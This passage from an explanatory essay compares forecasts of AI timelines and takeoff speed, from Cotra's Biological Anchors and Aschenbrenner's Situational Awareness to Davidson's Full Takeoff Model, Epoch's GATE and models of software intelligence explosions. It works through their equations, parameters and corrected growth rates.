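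Alexander credits Cotra with coming close on spending and chip prices, and thinks it was reasonable for her to ignore run length. But her variable was the cost of the whole training run, and a run that lasts 1.5 times as long costs 1.5 times as much. By that definition, spending grew about 2.5x a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, evidently Crox's report card, uses the same figure. The companies' total compute budgets are growing faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in November 2026 at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, though those budgets also cover experiments and serving customers.

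In another respect, the table makes her compute forecast look worse than it was, because 1.4x and 1.3x are her rates for the years after 2025. Her figures for 2025 multiply to a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which implies growth of over 4x a year since GPT-3. That was roughly right, as GPT-4.5, released that year, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Her limit on spending also changes the result. If a run's cost grows 2.5x a year from $1 billion, it reaches 1% of GDP in 2031 instead of the early 2040s, and after that it can grow only as fast as the economy. Faster spending uses up the same allowance sooner. Putting the measured rates into the version with the 2025 starting point and the limit gives:

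| Rates changed | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2053 |
| Compute only | 2050 |
| Algorithms only | 2035 |
| Both | 2033 |

In this calculation, algorithmic progress accounts for 17 or 18 of the 20 years, which supports Alexander's view that this one parameter made the forecast wrong. The calculation leaves out the cap on total algorithmic gains in Cotra's spreadsheet. A low cap would have kept the forecast date late even with the right growth rate.

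### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found that efficiency improved 1.7x a year, so the compute needed for the same performance halved every 16 months. She also used data on optimisation software, where the time to solve a standard set of problems halved every 13 months over 21 years, and a second-hand summary of a 2013 study of six fields, with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

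She then chose a slower rate than most of this evidence suggested. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test such as AlexNet's, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She called the size of the adjustment a matter of judgement and expected many readers to change it.

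With the unadjusted rate of 1.7x a year, the constant-rate calculation gives 2045 instead of 2053. Raising the rate to 3x gives 2037. About half of the error from algorithms therefore came from Cotra's adjustment and half from the evidence she started with, which measured progress on matching AlexNet. Alexander explains the second half by saying that this was an easy problem on which researchers had already found most of the gains, while frontier AI had much more room to improve.

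The 3x is itself uncertain. With Epoch's benchmark-based 6x a year, the all-measured date moves from 2032 to 2029.

### Whether the anchors were sound

An error in the compute requirement can move the forecast date as much as an error in the growth rate. *Takeoff speeds update* changes both inputs in Davidson's model, which originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Raising growth in effective compute from 2.5x to about 12x a year moves the date to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, with the old growth rates, moves it to 2032. Making both changes moves it to late 2028.

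The lower requirement rests on weaker evidence than the growth rates do. It starts from the assumption that the AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and works upwards. By the post's own account, that figure is hard to ground in evidence.

The threshold also matters less when growth is fast. Lowering it by 4 OOMs moves the forecast 11 years earlier at Cotra's 0.37 OOMs a year, but only four years earlier at the measured 1.03. Covering the 17 OOMs between the lifetime and evolution anchors takes 45 years at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one.

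Alexander thinks most of the premises were right. Bigger training runs kept producing better AI, effective compute was a workable measure of progress, and the anchors fit his sense of how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it has to go. That last judgement is subjective, and no one can check the anchors until TAI exists. He also attributes the improvement since 2020 to compute, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that algorithms have mattered more in recent years.

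*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes even this partial defence, pointing out that GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer when they answer. A commenter replies that longer reasoning gave a boost worth about two years and then becomes expensive, so it didn't change the long-run trend. Either way, a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed this source of improvement.

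The same post discusses AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to the report. He argued that a forecaster who doesn't understand how AGI will work can't get a good number by averaging guesses about it. An estimate built from five factors, each off by about 2x, will typically be off by less than 5x, because some of the errors cancel. This reasoning fails if one of the factors is irrelevant to the answer. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, but the amount of computation they did is weak evidence of how much it takes to produce a human mind.

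Alexander's defence is that the high and low anchors cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. This supports the median but not the width of the distribution, because the extreme anchors account for much of the probability of very early and very late dates.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended a more modest reading in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. Cotra went further and expected the analysis to give a useful median even if TAI came by a very different path, in a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Her record so far favours Karnofsky's reading. The premises were good enough to show that TAI could arrive within decades, but the median depended on a growth rate she had barely researched.

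### Situational Awareness up to AGI

Aschenbrenner uses the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as his reference point, rather than a biological comparison, and asks when effective compute will have grown by the same factor again.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs, perhaps 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
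| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives trend rates of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from compute and the same from algorithms, which add up to only 4 OOMs in four years. His best guess is 5, so it requires some growth above trend, such as a third OOM of compute, which he says would take a computing cluster costing over $100 billion.

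Situational Awareness bases its AGI milestone on an analogy with schooling. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so another jump of that size should produce something like an expert. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The arithmetic doesn't show that reaching this level takes 5 orders of magnitude rather than 3 or 8. At a growth rate of one order of magnitude a year, each additional one delays the predicted arrival of AGI by a year.

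*Situational Awareness* adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", meaning changes that make a trained model more useful without improving the underlying model. On mathematics problems, reasoning step by step can help as much as a more than 10x increase in compute. Human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to one over 100 times larger without that training. On a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, later training and better tools raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to nearly 40%, with no change to the underlying model.

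He expects the largest gain to come from longer thinking. A model that could use millions of tokens on a problem, the equivalent of months of human work, would use about 4 OOMs more than 2024 models could. In the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking replaced about 1 OOM of training. If the same ratio held for language models, 4 OOMs of thinking would replace about 3 OOMs of training.

Aschenbrenner leaves these gains out of the 5 OOMs because he can't put them on the same scale. This avoids false precision, but it means the date depends partly on gains he hasn't quantified. He also acknowledges that progress could stall if developers run out of text to train on. Llama 3, a 2024 model, was already trained on 15 trillion tokens, and one large public crawl of the web contains only about 30 trillion with duplicates removed.

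Aschenbrenner also expects growth to slow after this decade. *Summary of Situational Awareness* gives three reasons: spending can't outgrow the economy for long, chipmakers will have finished the one-time switch to hardware specialised for AI, and researchers will have found the easier algorithmic gains. Cotra's spending limit is based on the same idea but takes effect about ten years later.

At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of one OOM a year, the 12.3-OOM gap implied by Cotra's assumptions closes in 2032. Faster growth therefore accounts for 21 of the 26 years between the dates they forecast, and his lower threshold for AGI accounts for the other five.

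### The jump after AGI

Once AI can do AI research, Aschenbrenner expects it to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude at the usual rate, into a year or less. Situational Awareness first estimates how many automated researchers there would be. He estimates that by 2027 a leading company will have tens of millions of chips equivalent to the A100, an older AI chip that rents for about $1 an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour.

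If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, a trillion tokens an hour is the output of nearly 170 million people. *Situational Awareness* rounds this to 200 million and reserves half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million. The remaining chips could also run fewer AI copies at higher speed, such as a million at 100 times human speed.

Leading labs had a few hundred people doing this work, so research effort would rise roughly a million-fold. Aschenbrenner assumes this makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast.

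Situational Awareness derives the number of automated researchers from stated assumptions about chips, prices and human thinking speed, but it does not derive the tenfold speed-up in progress. It calls that figure conservative because research effort grows by a factor of a million. If the pace of progress rises as effort to the power λ, a tenfold speed-up implies λ = 1/6 and about 5 OOMs of progress in the first year. With λ = 0.1, the speed-up is 4x and the first year brings 2 OOMs. With λ = 0.3, the speed-up is 63x and the first year brings over 30 OOMs, more than Situational Awareness considers physically possible. Redwood Research's median for the first year after full automation is similar, at about 6 OOMs, and is also an informal estimate.

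Aschenbrenner considers the shortage of compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, since a million times more researchers would share the same chips. He argues that they could use those chips at least ten times better by testing ideas on small models, predicting results without running the experiment, and checking code so thoroughly that few runs fail. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save 3x to 10x on most projects. Their estimate is informed opinion and covers most of the tenfold gain he needs, but nobody had measured the savings.

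He also reports a counterargument from his friend James Bradbury. Academia has tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet the labs, with perhaps a thousand, produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics work on other topics and don't know the labs' unpublished methods. He adds that Google DeepMind reportedly had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI but didn't get far ahead. Several factors could explain each comparison, so neither shows how much adding researchers would help if compute stayed fixed.

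Automation may also be incomplete. If AI does 70% of a researcher's job, the 30% still done by people soon limits the pace of research. Aschenbrenner expects this to delay the jump by a couple of years. He forecasts a speed-up of 1.5x to 2x in 2026–27, over 3x in 2027–28 and 10x or more in 2028–29.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find, so the burst might fade. His answer can be put in terms of the returns to research, r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Above r = 1, each improvement yields more than enough extra research to pay for the next one of the same size, and progress accelerates. Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency rose 100-fold in four years while research effort at a leading lab rose perhaps 10-fold. Treating that rise in effort as the rise in cumulative input gives:

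r = log 100 / log 10 = 2

This estimate counts only people. Over the same four years, compute grew about 100-fold on his own trend, and researchers used some of it for experiments. If researchers and compute contribute equally to research, total input grew about 32-fold and r falls to 1.3. That is still above 1 and close to the 1.25 that *Takeoff speeds update* uses. After AGI, however, the chips for experiments would not multiply along with the researchers.

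Situational Awareness also has a fallback argument that doesn't need r above 1. If cumulative research input jumped 100,000-fold and r were only 0.5, efficiency would still rise by 2.5 orders of magnitude before progress slowed. This works only if each added researcher contributes fully to research input, so it also depends on the compute bottleneck being mild.

Finally, Aschenbrenner compares the 5 OOMs to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He attributes 3.5 to 4 OOMs of that earlier jump to more compute and only 1 to 2 to algorithms, whereas this one would have to come from algorithms alone. The two are comparable only if an OOM of algorithmic efficiency is as good as an OOM of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past decade's measured algorithmic gains depended on compute growing too. If that is still true at today's scale, ten years of research done in one year on the same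 hardware would yield less than 5 OOMs.

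## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE, which automate work task by task

Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up begins when AI can do a researcher's whole job, and he gives only a rough schedule for the years before that. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how much AI speeds up progress while it can do only part of the work. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's idea of a compute requirement but divides work into many tasks, which AI progressively takes over as effective compute grows. Automating some tasks speeds up the research needed to automate more of them.

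The model's main result is the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, so 20% of tasks represents about $10 trillion of work a year. A task counts as automatable if companies could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year and the world has enough chips to replace everyone doing it. In practice, companies may take much longer to adapt, so the economic effects may come later than the model's dates.

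### A compute threshold for every task

Every task has a threshold of effective compute, and AI can do the task once the largest training run passes it. Davidson's median requirement for doing all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, this is Cotra's median for transformative AI, 10³⁵ FLOP, multiplied by ten because AGI is harder. Davidson puts the threshold for 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. The distance between the two thresholds, 4 OOMs, is the effective compute gap. He considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

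The model's code derives the other thresholds from these two numbers. If the gap is G OOMs, the threshold for half of all tasks lies 4G/7 below the requirement for full automation, and the first tasks fall to AI 1.5G below it. For a gap of 4 OOMs, this gives:

| Share of tasks AI can do | OOMs below full automation | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| The first tasks | 6.0 | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 5% | 5.4 | 4 × 10³⁰ |
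| 10% | 4.9 | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10³² |
| 50% | 2.3 | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ |

Research tasks have slightly lower thresholds than tasks in the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be able to do 40% of AI research tasks.

### Why the remaining tasks hold output back

AI that writes ten times as much code is of limited use if the same few people still have to decide which experiments to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is infinite, either input can replace the other completely. Davidson's best guess for tasks is equivalent to σ = 2/3, which makes them poor substitutes for one another.

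With that value, if AI can do a share x of the tasks, output is:

Y = [x·a^(−1/2) + (1 − x)·h^(−1/2)]^(−2)

Here a is AI's output on each automated task and h is people's output on each remaining one. Suppose that before automation people produce one unit of every task, so Y = 1. When AI takes over half the tasks, people move to the other half and produce two units of each. If AI also supplies two units of each of its tasks, output doubles. Adding more AI then raises output as follows:

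| AI output per automated task | Y if σ = 0 | Y if σ = 2/3 | Y if σ is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.6 | 11 |
| 200 | 2 | 6.6 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 8 | Unlimited |

In the σ = 2/3 column, the first tenfold increase in AI's work more than doubles output, but the next adds only about 40%. With unlimited AI, the first term of the equation vanishes. Since people produce h = 1/(1 − x) on each remaining task, output can't exceed (1/(1 − x))³. For other values of σ below 1, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 3.

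AI that can do 20% of tasks therefore multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, depending on how many copies are running. At 50% of tasks the range is 2 to 8, at 75% it is 4 to 64, and at 90% it is 10 to 1,000. Most of the acceleration comes late, as AI learns the last few tasks.

Even AI that can do every cognitive task faces a limit, because some tasks need equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional equipment would raise world output about 6x and speed up hardware research about 100x. In software research, the corresponding limit is compute for experiments, which Aschenbrenner considered the most important bottleneck.

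### One step of the loop

According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model centers on three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and these tasks determine how much research gets done. That research improves the hardware and software used in the next step.

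If people still did all the research when effective compute reached 10³² FLOP and AI could do 20% of tasks, Davidson's assumptions would imply yearly growth of about 1.25x in spending, 1.26x in FLOP per dollar and 1.37x in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute would then grow by 2.15x, or 0.33 OOMs, a year.

Now suppose AI supplies ten times as much of each automated task as people supply of each remaining one. By the equation above, research input rises 1.7x. Hardware and software at first progress in proportion to research input, so FLOP per dollar now grows 1.48x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 1.70x. If spending growth is unchanged, effective compute grows 3.1x a year, or 0.5 OOMs.

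A year later, effective compute is 3 × 10³² FLOP. Interpolation between the thresholds implies that AI can do about 29% of tasks, compared with 26% if it had not helped with research. With 29% of tasks automated, the multiplier on research input rises from 1.7x to 2.2x. In the full model, automation also makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money for training runs.

Diminishing returns slow this acceleration, since each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. When cumulative research input doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times and algorithmic efficiency doubles 1.25 times (r = 1.25). The *Takeoff speeds report* bases the algorithmic figure on the AlexNet study, in which efficiency grew 52% a year while research input grew about 20%, giving r = 2.5. Davidson then halved this, copying the adjustment that helped make Cotra's forecast too late.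 Without the halving, the model would forecast AGI about three years earlier.

Investment follows a preset schedule. Until AI can automate 6% of tasks, spending on research grows at its historical rate. Investors then "wake up" to AI's potential, and growth in hardware research spending rises from about 4% a year to 17%. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and this increase can quickly cover one or two orders of magnitude of the gap. Spending on hardware research takes much longer to have an effect, because it must first add up to a large amount relative to all past research. If growth in yearly spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%.

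### About three years from 20% to 100%

Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would last if AI did no research. A rough calculation gave eight years for a gap of four orders of magnitude, and the full model, which includes more delays, gave about 12. When the model let AI do research and add to economic growth, the estimate fell from 12 years to about five.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. One run in ten took less than 0.8 years and one in ten took more than 12.5. The median was below five years partly because he discarded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. Discarding them lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The median was also lower because some draws made research much easier to automate than other work.

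His personal forecast has the same median of about three years but a wider range, with a 10% chance of under four months and a 10% chance of over 20 years. He widened it because the model leaves out sudden jumps in ability, delays in putting AI to use, and the time it takes to gather training data.

These runs use the same distribution of training requirements as Biological Anchors, and their median date for full automation is 2043. Other versions of the model differ slightly. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, and a best-guess run of the online version reaches full automation around 2040. Changing the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹ has a larger effect, moving the median date to 2033 and shortening takeoff to 1.7 years.

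Widening the effective compute gap while holding the AGI requirement fixed makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap widens from 4 to 6 OOMs, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 10³². Useful AI therefore arrives earlier and has more time to help develop AGI. Davidson presents this trade-off between slow takeoff and late AGI as a general lesson.

This holds only if the cause of the wider gap doesn't affect the model's other inputs. For example, if the gap is wide because the hardest tasks need data that companies struggle to collect, the lack of data could also discourage investment and make it harder for AI to take over work from people. AGI might then come later.

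Takeoff ends when AI can do everything, and progress is fastest around that point. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough calculation for AGI that takes 10³² FLOP to train. If the training run lasts four months, a tenth of its chips could then run about 100 million AI researchers, each using 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Davidson guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency will by then take 4 million researcher-years, 100 times as many as in the early 2020s. A hundred million researchers would do that in two weeks, which he rounds up to about a month. He expects AI far beyond human ability within a year of AGI, though a shortage of compute for experiments could slow it down. Each later doubling comes faster than the last only if r stays above 1.

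### What newer growth rates change

Like Cotra, Davidson expected effective compute to grow much more slowly than it did. Correcting this moves the forecast for full automation to 2034 in the online version, or to 2028 with the lower compute requirement discussed earlier.

This model calculates growth in algorithmic efficiency from other quantities, so raising it means changing one of them. The run that gives 2034 keeps r at 1.25 and has research input grow 2.4x a year, which reproduces the measured 3x yearly gain in efficiency (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). That growth in research input is far faster than the 20% to 42% a year that the *Takeoff speeds report* gives for three fields of machine learning between 2012 and 2020. If research input instead grew about 28% a year, close to what Davidson assumed, r would have to be over 4 to produce the same gain in efficiency.

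Both versions fit the past equally well but predict different takeoffs. When AI does the research, each doubling of cumulative research input produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency in one version and more than four in the other. Davidson's simulations let r range from 0.8 to 5, which covers both. Some of the measured gain may have come from training at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier years. If so, r would be lower for any given growth in research input.

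With the faster growth and the lower requirement, people and investment still drive most of the progress until late in takeoff. The pace barely changes until AI can do more than 80% of research tasks, which is consistent with the bottleneck equation. Effective compute then grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation.

### GATE makes investment a choice

Davidson lists the preset investment schedule among his model's limitations, because it ignores what investors stand to gain. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, investment depends on its payoff. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment. The planner's aim is to make the total value of present and future consumption as high as possible. This is the standard problem in the economics of long-run growth, with AI added to the list of things to invest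 in. In outline:

maximise Σ βᵗ·u(cₜ), subject to Yₜ = cₜ + Iₜ

Here c is consumption, u is the benefit people get from it, and β is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. Investment I covers chips and data centres, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. A dollar goes to chips only if it would raise future consumption more there than elsewhere.

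Investment feeds a loop of three modules. The first turns spending into effective compute, and the second turns effective compute into automated work. Compute for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute for running the trained models determines how much of each task gets done. Since both uses draw on the same stock of chips, the planner also has to choose between better AI and more of it. The third module calculates output:

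Y = F(N, K, R)

N combines the work of people and AI across all tasks, K is ordinary capital, and R is land and other resources in fixed supply. Doubling all three doubles output. Higher output pays for more investment, and the loop repeats. Because R can't grow, it may become the bottleneck after AI has automated everything else.

The planner's foresight could matter a lot, judging by numbers from the Full Takeoff Model. With Davidson's thresholds, increasing effective compute from 10³² to 10³³ FLOP raises the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to about 37%. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide, so the additional tasks are worth almost $9 trillion a year. A planner who knew this in advance would spend trillions of dollars to automate those tasks sooner. The planner would also start long before the investors in Davidson's model, who wait until AI can do 6% of tasks and then raise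 spending at a fixed rate.

In *GATE*, the main limit on the planner is the cost of expanding quickly. Doubling the number of chip factories in one year costs more than doubling it over five, so the planner spreads investment over time. The model also includes physical limits, such as energy supply and the heat that computers give off.

The basic version probably still overstates how fast investment would rise, because real investors don't know where the thresholds are and a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit. Epoch AI offers an optional addition for each problem. In the first, investors start with uncertain beliefs about how much compute automation takes and revise them as results come in. In the second, the planner ignores some of the benefits of research and so invests too little.

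*GATE* also models two extreme cases for the people whose work AI takes over, in which they either all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working. The choice affects how much the remaining tasks limit output. The earlier example, with half the tasks automated and σ = 2/3, assumed that displaced people moved to the other half, so output could rise at most 8x. If they stopped working instead, the limit would be 4x.

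For any set of assumptions, the model produces year-by-year paths for output, consumption, investment, the division of compute between training and use, and the share of tasks automated. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, because users can set the main inputs, including the compute needed for full automation. The model leaves out training data shortages and technical progress unrelated to AI.

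### Korinek and Suh change only the tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a simpler model with no feedback from automation to AI progress. They rank tasks by complexity, i, which they suggest measuring by the number of operations a machine needs to carry the task out. (Davidson's thresholds measure the compute needed to train the AI.) An automation index, I, rises at a fixed exponential rate. Machines can do any task with a complexity below I, and only people can do the rest:

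y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i < I
y(i) = ℓ(i) if i ≥ I

Here y(i) is the amount of a task that gets done, k(i) is the capital used for it, and ℓ(i) is the labour. Total output is:

Y = A·[∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the general level of productivity, and Φ(i) is the share of tasks with complexity up to i. As in the Full Takeoff Model, σ is below 1, so unautomated tasks are a bottleneck. The index grows at the same rate whatever happens in the economy, so the shape of Φ determines when full automation arrives.

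In their business-as-usual scenario, machines never take over every task, because there is no hardest task. The share of tasks more complex than i falls in proportion to i^(−α). The level of complexity machines can handle, I, grows as e^(gt), so the share of tasks left for people shrinks as e^(−αgt), and machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. If that fraction were 2%, people would still do 13% of tasks after a century. Output and wages keep rising about as fast as they did in rich countries over the past century.

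In the other scenarios with a definite end, there is a hardest task, and full automation arrives when the index reaches it:

T = ln(i_max / I₀) / g

Korinek and Suh choose distributions that put this date 20 years away in one scenario and five in another, the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. If the index doubled every six months, as the compute in the largest training runs did over the decade before, the hardest task would be 3 OOMs beyond the starting point in the five-year scenario and 12 OOMs in the 20-year one. If it doubled every two years instead, like the performance of computer chips, reaching a hardest task 3 OOMs away would take 20 years.

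Output grows about ten times as fast in the two AGI scenarios as under business as usual, with the strongest growth in the five-year one. Wages collapse as full automation approaches, because people then compete with machines at every task. They can also collapse earlier, as in a fourth scenario where AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Too many people then compete for the remaining work, and wages fall until businesses have built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

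Korinek and Suh add automated research in an extension of their model and find that enough of it can make growth take off. In their main scenarios, though, faster growth does not make full automation arrive sooner.

### What could fix the thresholds

All three models depend on how much compute each task takes, and nobody has measured this across the economy. Korinek and Suh work backwards from dates, and *GATE* lets users choose. Davidson looked for evidence, and his estimates of the gap disagree. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

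| Evidence | Best guess for the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in difficulty between tasks | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
| How fast AI improves within one field | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Some tasks need training with long-delayed feedback | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Automating only part of a job is hard | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

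The estimate from differences in difficulty begins with a set of language tests. Extrapolating the GPT models' scores suggests that AI will master the easiest of these tests 4 to 5 OOMs before the hardest. Davidson guesses that this should be lowered to 3 to allow for more efficient training, then raised by 2 because real jobs vary more than tests do.

The IQ estimate uses studies suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. At that rate, a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. The calculation extends the trend far beyond the range of human brain sizes, and it assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as people do. The report's counterexample is a calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers that someone with an IQ of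 45 can't multiply in their head.

Observing what current AI can do would help, but a single observation can't determine both the requirement and the gap. Suppose AI trained with 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute can do 1% of tasks. If the distance from 1% to 100% is 4.5 OOMs, full automation needs about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. If the distance is 8 OOMs, it needs 10³⁵ FLOP. With effective compute growing 12x a year and no help from AI, reaching full automation would take about four years in the first case and seven in the second.

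If the spacing in the Full Takeoff Model were right, two observations would be enough to estimate the gap. The thresholds for 5% and 10% of tasks are always one-seventh of the gap apart, so the gap would be seven times the distance between them. Multiplying by seven also magnifies errors, so a twofold error in compute (0.3 OOMs) would change the estimated gap by 2 OOMs.

The spacing is itself an assumption, and it makes the thresholds for easy tasks depend on the requirement for full automation. Suppose researchers discover that full automation needs 10³⁹ FLOP, not 10³⁶, while automating 20% of tasks still needs 10³². The gap grows to 7 OOMs, and the model lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks from 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, even though researchers have learned nothing new about easy tasks.

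Narrowing the gap instead shows how much the spacing can affect the date of AGI. Suppose a single algorithmic trick is enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, so the gap is close to zero. If the 20% threshold stays at 10³² FLOP, this brings AGI forward by little more than a year under the original spacing, because that spacing also makes the easy tasks harder. Under a different spacing that leaves the easy tasks unchanged, AGI comes 3.4 years earlier.

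The share of tasks AI can do is also hard to measure, because doing so requires judging what companies could automate within a year if they tried. AI's contribution to the economy is easier to observe, and Davidson equates 1% of tasks with about $500 billion a year. But companies take time to adopt AI, so its contribution can stay low even after it has become much more capable.

Early automation may also be a poor guide to how much remains. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with 100 basic tasks. Every job needs 90 of them, and AI is useful in a job only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI learned the tasks in random order, it would be of little use in most jobs until it had learned almost 90 of the 100. After learning about ten more, it could take over nearly every job.

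## Models of software progress after AI research is fully automated

Once AI can do every task in AI research, tasks that were hard to automate no longer hold progress back. The pace of progress then depends on whether the AI workforce that the same chips can run grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion.

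Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the contest between growing AI labour and harder research with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, they last three months and four and a half months, and progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings get shorter still if this pattern continues. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of copies doubles each time.

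### The feedback equation

The usual equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. With S for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, and leaving out a constant:

dS/dt = L^λ · S^(1−β)

The exponent λ is the return to research labour. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, a team of constant size improves S by the same percentage every year, whereas if β = 1, it adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

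While people do the research, L depends on how many of them companies hire. After full automation, a company runs its researchers on chips, and doubling S lets it run twice as many. L is then proportional to S, and the growth rate of S becomes:

(dS/dt) / S ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If it is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research, r, combine the two exponents:

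r = λ / β

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. This is the same r as in earlier models because, when λ = 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles S exactly 1/β times.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1/r − 1) when λ = 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.89 | 1.35 |
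| Time for five doublings (32x) | 4.0 months | 9.9 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) | 6.3 months | 53 months |
| Time until S becomes infinite | 9.2 months | Never |

With r = 0.7, progress fizzles out, but S rises 32-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to a year of today's AI progress from all sources, including new chips and higher spending. A company that stopped buying chips when AI research became fully automated could therefore have another year of fast progress even without an explosion.

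### Measuring r

Davidson's estimate of r for the Full Takeoff Model compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, and the feedback equation shows why this works. S grows steadily only if the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives:

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of L

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them from an Epoch AI analysis:

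| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 |

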